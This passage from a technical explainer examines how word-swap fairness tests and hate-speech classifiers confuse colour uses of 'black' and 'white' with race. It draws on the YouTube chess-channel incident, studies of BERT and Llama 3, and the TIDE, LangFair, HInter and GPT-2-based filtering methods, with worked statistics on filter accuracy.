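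A colour phrase missing from the program's list can still distort training. Suppose the model gives a black user and a white user the same recipe with black beans. If "black beans" is not on the list, the swap turns them into white beans, and the reward model may give the changed recipe a lower score. In the most elaborate training method, this counts as a gap between the two users, even though they received identical answers. Training then favours answers that score equally well after the swap, such as recipes that just call for beans.

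The sample code in TensorFlow's guide to preparing data for logit pairing replaces the letters "man" with "woman" wherever they occur, so it would turn "human" into "huwoman". The guide warns about this weakness. If a developer added "black" and "white" to the same code, it would change "black car" to "white car" in the training data and turn "blackmail" into "whitemail".

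## When the model under test confuses colour with race

A flip on a colour sentence is not evidence that the model treats racial groups unequally, but it may still reveal a fault in the model. A toxicity classifier that scores "The black bishop attacks the white king" higher than "The blue bishop attacks the green king" is probably treating two colour words as racial terms, and people who write about chess may have harmless comments removed.

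The cause can be the same as for the high toxicity scores of "gay". If human raters labelled many training comments containing "black" as hateful, a classifier can learn to treat the word itself as a sign of hate, whatever it describes.

### The chess channel

On 28 June 2020, YouTube blocked Antonio Radić's popular chess channel during a podcast with the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura. YouTube called the content "harmful and dangerous", gave no specific reason, and restored the channel within 24 hours. Radić speculated that talk of "black against white" had caused the block. According to Wired's *Why a YouTube Chat About Chess Got Flagged for Hate Speech* (2021), YouTube said only that the removal was a mistake.

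In *Are Chess Discussions Racist?* (2020), Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh tested whether hate-speech classifiers make this kind of error. They collected 681,995 comments on 8,818 videos from five chess channels, and over 60% of the comments came from Radić's channel. They could not test the software that had blocked him. "We don't know what tools YouTube uses," KhudaBukhsh said in Carnegie Mellon University's *AI May Mistake Chess Discussions as Racist Talk* (2021).

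The researchers instead ran two other classifiers on the comments. One was an existing model for Twitter posts. The other was based on BERT, an early language model from Google, and was trained on labelled posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. They then read a random sample of 1,000 comments that at least one classifier had flagged, and judged 82.4% harmless, 11.9% hateful and 5.7% unclear. They also checked 100 flagged comments for each classifier separately.

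| | Twitter classifier | Stormfront classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all comments flagged | 1.25% | 0.43% |
| Harmless, out of 100 flagged | 87 | 82 |
| Hateful, out of 100 flagged | 5 | 15 |
| Unclear, out of 100 flagged | 8 | 3 |

Multiplying the first two rows shows that the Twitter classifier wrongly flagged about 1.1% of all comments and the Stormfront classifier about 0.35%. By the same calculation, each correctly flagged about 0.06% of all comments as hateful. The Stormfront classifier therefore seems to have caught as much hate speech with a third of the false alarms, although 100 comments allow only a rough estimate. Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh suggest that this is because the forum posts it was trained on contained hate speech against black people in a wider range of contexts.

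### What the flagged comments can show

Because the researchers read only flagged comments, the 82.4% is the share of flags that were wrong. The chance that one of these classifiers flags a harmless chess comment is much lower, around 1% or less. *YouTube AI Wrongly Flags Chess Content as Hate Speech, Blocks Popular Channel* (2021), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's database of AI incidents, gives the first figure as if it were the second, stating that over 80% of chess-related comments could be misclassified. It also presents the chess terms as the established cause of the block.

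Where hate speech is rare, most of a classifier's flags will be wrong even if the classifier is fairly good. Suppose one comment in a thousand is hateful, and a classifier catches 90% of hateful comments and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In 100,000 comments, it flags 90 hateful and 999 harmless ones, so 92% of its flags are wrong. A high share of wrong flags on chess comments therefore does not by itself show that colour words confuse a classifier. The study also gives no estimate of how much hate speech the two classifiers missed, since nobody labelled the comments they did not flag.

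Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh say only that words such as "black", "white", "attack" and "threat" may trigger the classifiers. All five misclassified comments they print contain "black" or "white", but so do many ordinary chess comments. To find out which words mattered, they would have needed to change only the colour words in each comment.

Wired's journalists tried some of the comments on classifiers from Facebook and Jigsaw, a Google sister company. A sentence about the white king moving to G1 to end black's attack came out as 90% likely not to be hate speech. Another, which called White's attack on Black "brutal" and had White "stomping all over" Black's defences, came out as more than 60% likely to be hate speech. Both sentences name both colours, so the colour words alone cannot explain the difference. The violent wording may have raised the score by itself, or only in combination with "black"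 and "white".

The study ends with a word analogy: black is to slave as white is to what? The researchers tried it on word vectors from the chess comments and from comments on the YouTube channels of Fox News and CNN. The usual method is to calculate

v(slave) − v(black) + v(white)

and look for the word whose vector is closest to the result. The answer was "slavemaster" for both news channels and "slave" for the chess comments. The formula suggests a simple reason. In chess, Black and White do the same things, so their vectors should be similar. They then nearly cancel out, which leaves the vector for "slave". A single analogy is thin evidence, but it illustrates how the vector for an ambiguous word depends on which sense dominates the text.

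### Separate sentences for the two senses

Zhou, Kaneko and Bollegala took a more controlled approach in *Sense Embeddings are also Biased*, writing separate pleasant and unpleasant test sentences for each sense of "black". The race sentences include "Black people are friendly" and "Black people are arrogant", and the colour sentences include "The black dress is elegant" and "The black dress is ugly". They tested the base and large sizes of BERT and of SenseBERT, a variant also trained to predict broad categories of word meaning.

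These models estimate how likely each word is in its sentence. For a sentence S with words w₁ to wₙ, the researchers average the logarithms of these probabilities:

PLL(S) = (1/n) · Σ log P(wᵢ | S)

They then compare the unpleasant sentence in each pair with the pleasant one:

bias score = (percentage of pairs in which the unpleasant sentence has the higher PLL) − 50

A model with no preference scores 0. A score of 50 means the model always rates the unpleasant sentence as more likely, and −50 means it never does. The last column below, which is not in the paper, averages the two scores.

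| Model | Race sentences | Colour sentences | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 10.2 | −6.6 | 1.8 |
| SenseBERT base | 14.8 | −3.0 | 5.9 |
| BERT large | −17.6 | −8.9 | −13.2 |
| SenseBERT large | 0.0 | 9.8 | 4.9 |

BERT base preferred the unpleasant sentence in about 60% of the pairs about people and 43% of the pairs about things. Its average score of 1.8 makes it look almost neutral, and in a collection with 39% race sentences the two scores would cancel out. Averaging instead makes the large SenseBERT look biased against black people, although its score on the race sentences is exactly zero and the apparent bias comes entirely from sentences about things like dresses. Flip rates cannot cancel in this way because they are never negative.

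Older sets of word vectors with only one vector per word cannot separate the senses. LMMS, a set with one vector per sense, scored 4.64 for race and 1.64 for colour, on a different scale. Averaging all the sense vectors of "black" into one changed both scores to 5.36, higher than either separate score.

The race scores are weak evidence about any particular model. All 733 test cases for "black" come from four templates, five pleasant words and five unpleasant ones. The race score changes sign between the two sizes of BERT. The set has no matching sentences about white people, so a model that gives "arrogant" a higher probability than "friendly" after every group's name would look biased against black people.

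### Newer models

These early classifiers and BERT models are long out of date. Researchers have found the opposite confusion in a newer model, which treats "black" and "white" as colours when a reader might take them as race. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared the base version of Meta's Llama 3 70B with an aligned version, which Meta had trained further to behave acceptably. Some prompts asked the model to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet". A model without a preference would pair "black" with the negative word half the time.

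| Version and prompt | "Black" or a typically black name paired with the negative word |
|---|---|
| Base model, "black" and "white" | 64.1% |
| Aligned model, "black" and "white" | 91.4% |
| Aligned model, prompt indicates colours | 93.6% |
| Aligned model, names such as DeShawn and Jake | 38.5% |

When asked directly whether it agreed with such associations, the aligned model gave a biased answer to 8% of the prompts, compared with 50% for the base model. On the pairing task, it behaved almost the same with the bare words as with explicit colours. In the smaller 8B version, Sun and colleagues copied the internal representation of "black" or "white" from a pairing prompt into a question about whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. This shifted the aligned model's answer towards colour about as much as when the original prompt named colours explicitly. The base model's answer leaned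 very slightly towards race.

The researchers conclude that safety training does not take effect when the model does not recognise a reference to race. They count a pairing as biased if someone could plausibly take it as racial, whatever the speaker meant. When they fine-tuned the 8B model on 431 examples that treated ambiguous uses as race, its rate of biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 42.4%, so the way it interprets the words affects its answers. The model may also be repeating the many English phrases in which black is bad and white is innocent, such as "black mark" and "white lie", which would fit the 93.6% in the colour condition.

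This remedy might bring back the chess problem, because a model that has learned to read an ambiguous "black" as race could do the same in a comment about a bishop. Sun and colleagues tested the retrained model on other questions about race but not on harmless colour sentences, and they warn of possible side effects in other applications. The two senses also overlap inside some models. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) lists "dark" and the Chinese word for black among the words promoted by one neuron associated with Black identity, though this doesn't prove that a model's answers confuse the two senses.

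No published test of current moderation systems seems to treat colour sentences as a separate group. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial services in 2024 with over five million queries. Perspective, Jigsaw's classifier, wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless statements in ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of statements about social groups. "Black" was among the five words that contributed most to these errors, but in such a collection it presumably refers mostly to people. The audit's substitution test on real posts matched words regardless of meaning, so it does not separate colour from race either.

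Detectors still react to identity terms in harmless text. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports that Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people but also flagged 508 harmless ones. One harmless text that detectors got wrong begins "Gay people are awesome".

Newer language models do much better on standard tests. In September 2026, Wang and Song ran four models from Chinese developers on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short test cases (*Same Sentence, Different Construct*, 2026). Each model's accuracy on hateful cases and its accuracy on harmless cases averaged at least 95%. The HateCheck cases closest to colour sentences come from 30 templates with harmless words spelled like slurs. Those words, along with slurs that members of a group have reclaimed, account for many of the remaining false alarms on cases about gay people.

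Wang and Song's results also show why different kinds of sentences need separate scores. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless cases about black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But eight of the 13 false alarms for black people were on reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. On sentences worded identically for all seven groups, the excess for black people was only 3.6 percentage points.

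### A control group of colour sentences

A tester who finds colour sentences among the matches can score them separately as a control group instead of discarding them. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) uses a similar design to study chatbots that refuse harmless requests. Its 580 prompts include safe ones with dangerous-looking words and unsafe ones for comparison, and each prompt has a label marking the words that might cause a refusal.

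Some developers already try to prevent the colour error. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026), a study of charging decisions made without knowledge of race, uses a language model to check redacted text for any remaining mention of a person's race. The model's prompt includes the rule "NEVER flag colors mentioned outside of a racial context". A control group of sentences about black cars and white shirts would show how well the model follows this rule.

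The flip rate misses errors that a model makes on both members of a pair, so a tester also needs to count the harmless colour sentences that the model flags.

To test whether the colour words cause these errors, the tester can replace them with colours that do not name races. Blue and green are safer than red and yellow, which people have also used as racial terms. If the tester also varies the violent wording, there are four kinds of sentence, shown here with invented flag rates.

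| | Black and white | Blue and green |
|---|---|---|
| Violent | White's attack on Black is brutal. (12%) | Blue's attack on Green is brutal. (4%) |
| Peaceful | White offers Black a draw. (1%) | Blue offers Green a draw. (1%) |

In this example, violent wording raises the flag rate by 3 points with blue and green, and by 11 points with black and white. The classifier reacts somewhat to violence in general, but the extra 8 points appear only when violence and the racially ambiguous colours occur together, so a test with only peaceful sentences would have missed the problem.

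The control group also has to be large if errors are rare. At the Stormfront classifier's rate of about 0.35%, a random sample of 100 harmless chess comments would contain no false alarm about 70% of the time. With 1,000 comments, that chance falls to about 3%. A tester can save effort by concentrating on difficult cases, such as the harmless comments that Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh found among those flagged. But the error rate on such comments does not apply to chess comments in general. It would also make the two 2020 classifiers look worse than newer models, because the researchers selected comments that those two classifiers had got wrong.

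Developers can run the control group before and after they retrain a model. If flips on race sentences become rarer but the model flags more harmless colour sentences, retraining has reduced one fault and increased another, though an average of the two scores could stay the same.

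## Filters that read the context before a word is swapped

A sense filter is a rule or model that checks what a matched word describes before the word is swapped, which can prevent many wrong swaps. It should allow a swap of "black" in "the black driver" but not in "the black car". Some filters look only at the next word, some analyse the grammar of the sentence, and some use a language model. Any of them can also exclude a real mention of race, so the test may lose some valid cases.

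### How TIDE follows the grammar

Klu and Sethi's tool, built at Google, uses grammar. It starts from a lexicon of 15,123 terms for race, nationality, ethnicity, religion, gender and sexuality. About two-thirds of the entries combine an identity term with a person noun, as in "trans folks". Each entry also records whether the term has a meaning unrelated to identity, as "trans" does but "trans folks" does not.

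The tool then works in four steps:

1. It splits the text into words, labels each as a noun, adjective and so on, and links each word to the one it depends on. In "the black driver", "black" depends on "driver". An open-source language library called spaCy does this part.
2. It searches the words for terms in the lexicon, including plurals and other variants.
3. It searches for person nouns.
4. It follows the links, keeping identity terms that modify person nouns and dropping those that modify other nouns. It can also follow an "and", so both adjectives in "black and Hispanic voters" count as describing voters.

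The third step is difficult. One version of the tool uses a list of person nouns from Wiktionary. Klu and Sethi cite the category "English terms of address" as its source. This category covers words for speaking to someone, such as "sir", so the list may well lack "driver" or "juror". Another version uses WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning, to check whether a noun is closer to "person" and "people" or to "object" and "thing". But nouns can be ambiguous too. "Driver" can also mean a golf club, and "bishop", "king" and "knight" can also mean chess pieces.

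The tool also counts names of people, nationalities and places as person nouns. This should let it keep "black" in "black America", where no ordinary person noun follows.

### Five phrases worked out by hand

The table shows the published rules applied by hand, assuming the tool recognises "driver" and "man" as person nouns. The tool itself might analyse some phrases differently.

| Phrase | What the colour word depends on | Result | Correct? |
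|---|---|---|---|
| the black driver | "driver" | keep | yes |
| the black car's driver | "car" | drop | yes |
| he is black | the verb "is" | probably drop | no |
| the white one | "one" | unclear | depends on the previous sentence |
| a white man in a black suit | "white" on "man", "black" on "suit" | keep "white", drop "black" | yes |

A filter that uses grammar can reject "black" in "the black car's driver" because the word modifies "car". A simpler filter that accepted any person noun within three words would keep it because "driver" is nearby.

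In "he is black", the adjective does not modify a noun. A filter could trace "black" through the verb to its subject, then keep the word for swapping if the subject is "he" and exclude it if the subject is "it". Klu and Sethi do not describe this step. Even with this step, a filter could wrongly keep "black" in a chess video, where "he is black" may only mean that the player has the black pieces.

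"The white one" could follow "Two drivers were stopped" or "Two cars were stopped". The phrase has the same grammar in both cases, so a filter that reads one sentence at a time cannot reliably determine whether "white" refers to race or colour.

In the last phrase, the program has to change one colour word and leave the other alone. The filter therefore has to pass on the position of each word it keeps, rather than just report that the sentence mentions race. Otherwise the copy might describe "a black man in a white suit".

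The grammar rule fails in a more basic way when a word for race modifies a noun that does not name a person. The rule drops "white privilege", "the black vote" and "black neighbourhoods", although all three refer to people. It may also wrongly keep both colours in "the black bishop attacks the white king", because "bishop" and "king" can name people. "The black cab driver" is ambiguous even to a human reader, because either the cab or the driver could be black.

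### Scores on news comments

Klu and Sethi tested six versions of their tool on CivilComments, a collection of comments on news articles that human raters had labelled. They measured F1, a score that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of correct labels, FP the number of false matches, and FN the number of real mentions the tool missed. Klu and Sethi trained a recogniser on labelled comments, and it scored highest, with 91.92%. Matching dictionary forms scored 91.13% and exact matching 91.11%. The versions with a person-noun filter scored lower overall, which they attribute to the real mentions these filters missed.

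Their appendix gives the errors for each category. In the table below, "race" includes nationality and ethnicity, and "all errors" combines false matches and misses.

| Method | Race: false matches | Race: misses | Race: all errors | Religion: all errors | Gender and sexuality: all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 4,523 | 27 | 4,550 | 1,010 | 2,636 |
| Dictionary form | 4,079 | 32 | 4,111 | 1,495 | 2,373 |
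| Dictionary form, person-noun list | 2,764 | 586 | 3,350 | 1,735 | 2,454 |
| Dictionary form, WordNet similarity | 3,309 | 570 | 3,879 | 1,299 | 2,735 |
| Trained recogniser | 3,421 | 38 | 3,459 | 1,410 | 2,316 |

For race, the person-noun list removed 1,315 false matches and lost 554 real mentions. About 30% of the matches it dropped were real mentions, but it still made fewer errors than matching without a filter. In the other two categories, it made more errors than no filter. Words such as "Muslim" and "lesbian" seldom mean anything unrelated to identity, so a filter has few false matches to remove and can easily drop real mentions, as in "Muslim countries".

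These counts do not quite fit the reported ranking. Pooling the errors from all three categories would give the person-noun list an F1 of about 91.4%, slightly above the 91.13% for dictionary forms alone, though Klu and Sethi may have averaged the categories differently. With WordNet similarity, misses for religion fell from 1,298 to 1,126, but a filter can only remove matches, so it cannot reduce misses. That version must differ from plain matching in some other way, so the comparison does not isolate the filter's effect.

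The trained recogniser looks better than either filter, because it removed 658 false matches for race and added only six misses. But that advantage may come mainly from words other than colours, because the recogniser probably learned little about colours. Klu and Sethi used a comment's labels for training only if exact matching and the human raters agreed on them. If a comment mentioned a black car and no racial group, exact matching would label it as race and the raters would not, so the training data would leave out that label.

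None of these scores is specific to "black" or "white". They also apply to whole comments, while a substitution test requires a decision about each word. If a comment mentions "a Chinese man in a black coat", the race label is correct even if the tool assigned it because of "black", but a program that relied on that match would replace the word describing the coat.

### When a filter is worth using

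Filters may have helped so little because "black" nearly always refers to race in political comments, which leaves few colour uses to remove. A short calculation shows that this could happen. Let p again be the share of matches with the race sense. Let a be the share of race uses that the filter keeps, and b the share of colour uses that it keeps by mistake. Without a filter, precision is p and recall is 100%, so

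F1 without filter = 2p / (1 + p)

With the filter, the correct matches are p·a, the false ones (1 − p)·b and the missed ones p·(1 − a), which gives

F1 with filter = 2pa / (p + pa + (1 − p)·b)

The filter improves F1 only if

p < (a − b) / (1 − b)

A filter that keeps 90% of race uses and 10% of colour uses improves F1 over keeping every match only if fewer than about 89% of the matches refer to race. F1 rises from 57% to 88% when 40% of the matches refer to race, but falls from 97% to 94% when 95% do.

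Political comments may also make the filter worse, because they often contain phrases like "white privilege" and "the black vote". If the filter keeps only 70% of race uses, it improves F1 only when p is below about 67%.

Klu and Sethi's data cannot show how much each effect contributed. Their race category includes thousands of terms for nationalities, so phrases like "the Chinese government" may account for many of the errors. They repeated the evaluation on C4, a collection of web pages, but it has no human labels, so they treated exact matches as correct. A filter that correctly excluded "black" in "black car" would therefore be marked wrong. To test the explanation, someone would need to label uses of "black" in political comments and in another kind of text, then run the same filter on both.

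F1 is also the wrong measure for some purposes, because it gives both kinds of error the same weight. In a substitution test, losing a random tenth of the race sentences mostly makes the result less precise, while wrong swaps push it up or down. In the earlier invented example, model A reacted more to race than model B, but the colour swaps made B look worse. A filter with a = 90% and b = 10% would keep 360 of the 400 race texts and 60 of the 600 colour texts. The measured rates would be 8.7% for A and 5.1% for B, which is the right order.

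This assumes that the model responds to the sentences about race that the filter drops as it does to those it keeps. If the model flips most often on phrases like "white privilege" and the filter drops them, the measured flip rate will be too low. A tester can check this by labelling a sample of the dropped sentences and running the model on those that mention race.

Filtering only ambiguous terms also makes sense. The lexicon already marks terms with other meanings, so a program could check "black" and "straight" in context but accept "trans folks" without checking. This would avoid many of the losses in the religion category.

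The remaining errors do less harm if the program deletes a word instead of replacing it. TensorFlow recommends deletion as sufficient in most cases for counterfactual logit pairing, the training method that penalises different scores for the two texts. "The black car was stopped" then becomes "The car was stopped", which omits a detail but adds nothing false. Klu and Sethi tried both in training. Compared with the original classifier, the flip rate for the Black group fell by 0.09 percentage points with deletion and rose by 0.36 points with replacement. They attribute the difference to the number of possible replacements, because the training library could use only one for each text. However, deletion cannot show whether a model treats black and white drivers differently, because it compares a text that names a group with one that does not.

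### LangFair and the following word

LangFair, CVS Health's testing tool, appears to use a simpler rule. The matches shown in CVS Health's walkthrough include the single words "blacks", "whites" and "latinos" and the two-word phrase "white people". This suggests that the tool searches for the whole phrase, since a search for "white" would presumably have returned only that word. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of LangFair*, a copy of the tool's release notes, lists a change in version 0.6.8 called "update race words requiring context".

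LangFair seems to accept some race words only as part of a longer phrase, but it is not certain that "black" and "white" need a person noun after them. CVS Health's *langfair.generator.counterfactual.CounterfactualGenerator*, the reference page for the part that makes the swaps, mentions no rule about context. CVS Health's *langfair.constants.word_lists* describes lists of names, gender words, adjectives and professions, but not the race words. A user can check by running a few sentences, such as "The black car was stopped" and "He is black", through the tool's search function, which returns the words it finds in each text.

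If the rule requires a person noun immediately after the colour word, it will miss "a black female driver", "black and Hispanic voters" and "most of the jurors were white". It could also wrongly match "a white people carrier", since "people carrier" is British English for a large family car. A filter that follows the grammar could handle all of these examples correctly except the one about jurors.

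Unfinished sentences are also a problem. The walkthrough uses RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence beginnings for a model to complete, and its example prompt stops after "according to a recent". If a prompt ended with "They saw a black", neither the rule nor a human reader could tell what "black" described, because the model would not have supplied the noun yet.

In LangFair, missed mentions of a group can cause the tool to skip a test, not just reduce the sample. The tool first checks for "fairness through unawareness", which here means that the prompts contain no words for the groups being compared. Bouchard and colleagues explain that its automatic mode creates swapped prompts only if this check finds such words. If a hospital's prompts mention race only in the form "the patient is black", a rule that requires a person noun after "black" would find nothing, and the tool would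 skip the substitution test for race. A search for single words has the opposite fault, because prompts about black used cars could trigger a test for racial bias.

LangFair also applies its word lists to the model's answers. Some of its measures count how many words two answers share, so the tool first masks the words that should differ. Bouchard gives the example of "then he drove his car to work" and "then she drove her car to work", which differ only in their pronouns. If the search for race words misses "she is black" in one answer and "she is white" in the other, the colour words stay unmasked and make the answers look less similar. A search that matches colours too freely can hide a real difference, such as a black suit in one answer and a white suit in the other.

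Users can replace the built-in lists with their own, but they need to check the lists they supply. The example on CVS Health's reference page puts "woman" in the list for men and "man" in the list for women.

A tool's error rate on one set of prompts may not apply to another, whatever rule the tool uses. Bouchard found that fairness scores varied more between sets of prompts for the same model than between models on the same prompts. This was partly because the prompts asked for different things, such as summarising a conversation or continuing a sentence. These differences also affect how often a person noun follows "black".

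### Capital letters as a clue

Since 2020, many style guides have recommended capitalising "Black" when it refers to people. A typical style note, from the organisation Food Shift, uses "Black" for people and cultures of African origin and "black" for the colour. It also capitalises "Indigenous" for people, but not for things that originate in a place, such as plants.

In edited text that follows a style guide that capitalises "Black" for people, a capital in the middle of a sentence is good evidence that the word refers to race. But Food Shift leaves "white" in lower case when it describes people, so a filter that relied on capitals would find mentions of Black drivers and miss mentions of white ones. The test would then contain far more texts that originally mentioned Black people than white people.

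Capitalisation also complicates the swap. A program that turns "the Black driver" into "the White driver" keeps the capital, but Food Shift avoids "White" because white supremacist groups write it that way. A model trained on a lot of online text might react to that spelling. If the program writes "the white driver" instead, the two versions differ in capitalisation as well as race. A tester can check whether this matters by also comparing "the Black driver" with "the black driver".

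Capitals are much less useful in informal text. People who type quickly often leave them out, and a headline or an angry comment may capitalise everything. A colour word also gets a capital when it starts a sentence or is used as a surname or brand name. Older texts normally use lower-case "black" for people. Chess writers often capitalise "Black" and "White" for the two players, so "White's attack on Black is brutal" has the capitals that suggest people. A grammatical filter would not drop either word, because it finds no noun for a thing.

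Some programs discard capitalisation before a filter can use it as a clue to whether "black" means a race or a colour. In their fairness experiments, Klu and Sethi converted all comments to lower case before searching them. This helps a program match words regardless of capitalisation, but it removes the difference between "Black" and "black". A program can preserve the difference by searching a lower-case copy and keeping the original for the filter.

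### Asking a language model

Word-sense disambiguation is the long-standing language-processing task of choosing which meaning a word has in a sentence. Traditional systems pick from the senses listed in a dictionary such as WordNet, which has separate senses of "black" for the colour and the racial group. A language model can answer the simpler question of whether "black" describes people in a given sentence.

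A tester would first search for every "black" and "white", then send each match to the model with the surrounding sentences and the word's position. The model would label each match "people", "something else" or "unclear", and the program would swap only the words labelled "people". With enough context, this can handle cases that rules based on nouns get wrong. The sentence before "the white one" often shows whether it refers to a driver or a car, and a model can classify "white privilege" as being about people and a black bishop in a chess comment as something else.

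An average score on a general word-sense test is a poor guide to how well this will work, because a model can do well across many words and still make mistakes with "black". The tester needs the two error rates a and b for each ambiguous word, measured on the kind of text in the fairness test. A few hundred labelled sentences will reveal large faults but cannot rule out small ones. If a model makes no mistakes on 200 colour sentences, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at the 95% confidence level.

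Even a filter that wrongly keeps only 1.5% of colour uses can let through too many where colours are very common. Suppose that only 50 of 1,000 matches in a set of image captions refer to race. If the filter keeps all 50, it also keeps about 14 of the 950 captions that refer to colours, and these make up 22% of the texts it keeps. In political comments where 95% of matches refer to race (p = 0.95), less than 0.1% of the texts it keeps would be about colours.

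A language model used as a filter may also share the faults of the model under test. Sun and colleagues found, for example, that Meta's aligned Llama 3 tended to miss the racial sense of an ambiguous "black". If the filter has the same tendency, it will remove sentences on which the tested model is likely to show bias, and the test will understate that bias. Using a filter from another developer reduces this risk, but developers train their models on similar text and for similar behaviour, so a person should still read some of the sentences the filter removes.

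The computation a filter needs is less of an obstacle in a test than in training, where a program may have to check every answer the model writes. In a test, the filter reads only the texts that contain an ambiguous term, and it reads each one once. The tester can save the filter's decisions and reuse them for every model, so all the models are tested on the same sentences. If the filter ran again for each model, its decisions might vary slightly, and part of the difference between two flip rates could come from the choice of sentences.

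## Checking or rewriting the changed sentence

A tester can also make every swap first and then discard the faulty copies, or have a model rewrite the whole sentence instead of exchanging one word. Both approaches can deal with broken grammar, such as "a Asian driver", which a sense filter does not check for. Colour errors are harder to catch at this stage because the copy is often a normal sentence, such as "The white car was stopped", that is not about race.

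### Comparing the grammar

*HINTER* (Souani, Soremekun and colleagues, 2025) describes HInter, a tool that compares the grammar of a text before and after a swap. The tool looks for intersectional bias, meaning unequal treatment that depends on a combination of attributes such as race and gender, so it often makes two swaps in the same text. Its dictionary has 116 words for race, 230 for gender and 98 for the body, all taken from a collection of annotated social media posts.

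The check has three steps:

1. It splits both texts into sentences and rejects the copy if the number of sentences has changed.
2. It labels every word as a noun, adjective and so on, and compares the two sequences of labels.
3. It labels the grammatical link between each word and the word it depends on, and compares those sequences too.

If a sentence gets longer or shorter, the check allows as many mismatches as there are added or missing words, so "man" can become "disabled man". If the length stays the same, it allows none.

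When "the black dress" becomes "the white dress", both versions consist of a determiner, an adjective and a noun, and the adjective modifies the noun in both, so the copy should pass HInter's check. "The black driver" and "the white driver" produce exactly the same labels, so the check cannot separate the two cases. The parser identifies which noun "black" modifies, and a rule requiring a person noun would use that information, but HInter compares only the type of link.

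The check can catch swaps that disturb the grammar. "Straight" is an adverb in "Drive straight home", but a parser would probably label "gay" in "Drive gay home" as an adjective, so that copy should fail the check. "Black" and "white" nearly always have the same grammatical role, so copies that swap them as colours are among the most likely to pass.

The check discarded 129 million (97.58%) of the 132 million copies that HInter made from film reviews and legal documents. Many of the discarded copies may have made sense, because one changed label can be enough to reject a whole document, and Souani and colleagues found that longer texts were more likely to fail. They count every changed answer on a discarded copy as a false alarm, which gives 7.6 million false alarms and 780,000 real errors. Because they treat the check's decisions as correct, these figures show how much it removes but not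 how often it is right.

A separate test with the writing tool Grammarly suggests that the check favours grammatical text. Copies that passed scored 79.5 on average, about the same as their originals (78.7), while discarded copies scored 73.4 and their originals 78.4. But "the white dress" is grammatical, so a grammar score would not catch this swap either.

One bias the paper reports shows what kind of changed sentence can pass the check. A reviewer of the Disney cartoon *The Aristocats* writes that not many people have seen it and calls it "so funny and cute". HInter replaced "people" with "non-masculine people" and "cute" with "manly", first separately and then together, and asked GPT-3.5 whether each version was positive or negative.

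| Who has not seen the film | The film is funny and… | GPT-3.5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| people | cute | positive |
| non-masculine people | cute | positive |
| people | manly | positive |
| non-masculine people | manly | negative |

HInter compares the last version with the first and reports a bias involving gender and body, although "cute" describes a cartoon and the review does not mention anyone's body. The grammar check accepts the swap because both words are adjectives in the same position. The last two versions differ only in the group of viewers, so GPT-3.5's output may have changed because of gender, or just because the sentence is odd.

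Souani and colleagues call this a hidden bias because neither swap changes the answer by itself. They found that 16.62% of the intersectional errors were hidden, but do not report how many of these involved a word that described a thing instead of a person.

### Comparing probabilities

A language model can help check more than grammar, because it estimates how probable each word is given the words before it. Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, used these estimates to choose training pairs for hate-speech classifiers. They wanted to avoid pairs that deserve different outputs, which Garg and colleagues call asymmetric counterfactuals. Garg and colleagues had warned that requiring equal scores for stereotypes can harm the more vulnerable group. For example, a sentence that tells Mexicans to go back to their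 countries remains hate speech if "Hispanics" replaces "Mexicans", but Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues consider that "women" would change the label.

Their method swaps in each of 77 group terms and scores every version with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The score of a sentence x is the sum of the logarithms of its word probabilities:

log P(x) = Σ log P(xᵢ | x₀, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The method keeps a copy x′ only if

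P(x′) ≥ P(x)

The copy therefore has to be at least as probable as the original. In the invented example below, the two versions of each sentence differ only in how probable the noun is after the colour word.

| Original | Copy | Noun's probability in the original | Noun's probability in the copy | Copy ÷ original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The White House declined. | The Black House declined. | 60% | 0.1% | 0.002 |
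| The black car was stopped. | The white car was stopped. | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.2 |
| The black driver was stopped. | The white driver was stopped. | 0.10% | 0.08% | 0.8 |

The rule correctly rejects the Black House. But it keeps the white car, which is slightly more probable than the black one, and rejects the white driver, the only valid swap of the three. A two-sided rule that accepted any copy between half and twice as probable as the original would keep both the driver and the car. Both versions should reject broken phrases such as "black blood cells", but they can't detect a colour swap that produces an equally ordinary sentence.

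The one-sided rule also makes the result depend on which version someone happened to write. With these numbers, a text about a black car would enter the test, but one about a white car would not. For texts about people, the effect could be systematic. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* points out that people write about "transgender athletes" but usually just "athletes" for everyone else. If writers mention that a driver is black more often than that a driver is white, "the white driver" will tend to be the less probable phrase, and the rule will discard many valid copies. The sum also tends to fall with every extra word, so replacements such as "African American" are at a disadvantage.

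Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tried the scores on about two million posts from Gab, a social network, each of which mentioned one group. In 2.9% of the posts, the original term was more probable than all the others, so the rule would keep no copies. Three of the researchers then tried to pick the missing term from four options in 500 of these posts. They were right 75% of the time on average, where guessing would give 25%. In a second test, they chose which of two swaps better preserved a sentence, and agreed with GPT-2 on 63% of items, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-2's scores were therefore much more reliable for detecting that a text was about a particular group than for choosing between replacements. The researchers did not score colour uses separately.

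The method worked well for its intended purpose. On a set of labelled Gab posts, training with the selected pairs cut the score gap on neutral template sentences from 1.99 to 0.87 and left the classifier's F1 at 73.3%. Training on all swaps of harmless posts left the gap at 1.98 and lowered F1 to 70.0%.

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues deliberately use GPT-2's stereotypes to find sentences tied to one group, but their rule can remove sentences that a fairness test needs. If GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to a sentence about crime with "black" than with "white", the rule discards the white copy. The test then loses a sentence on which another model with the same stereotype might have changed its prediction.

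### PANDA and its rewriting model

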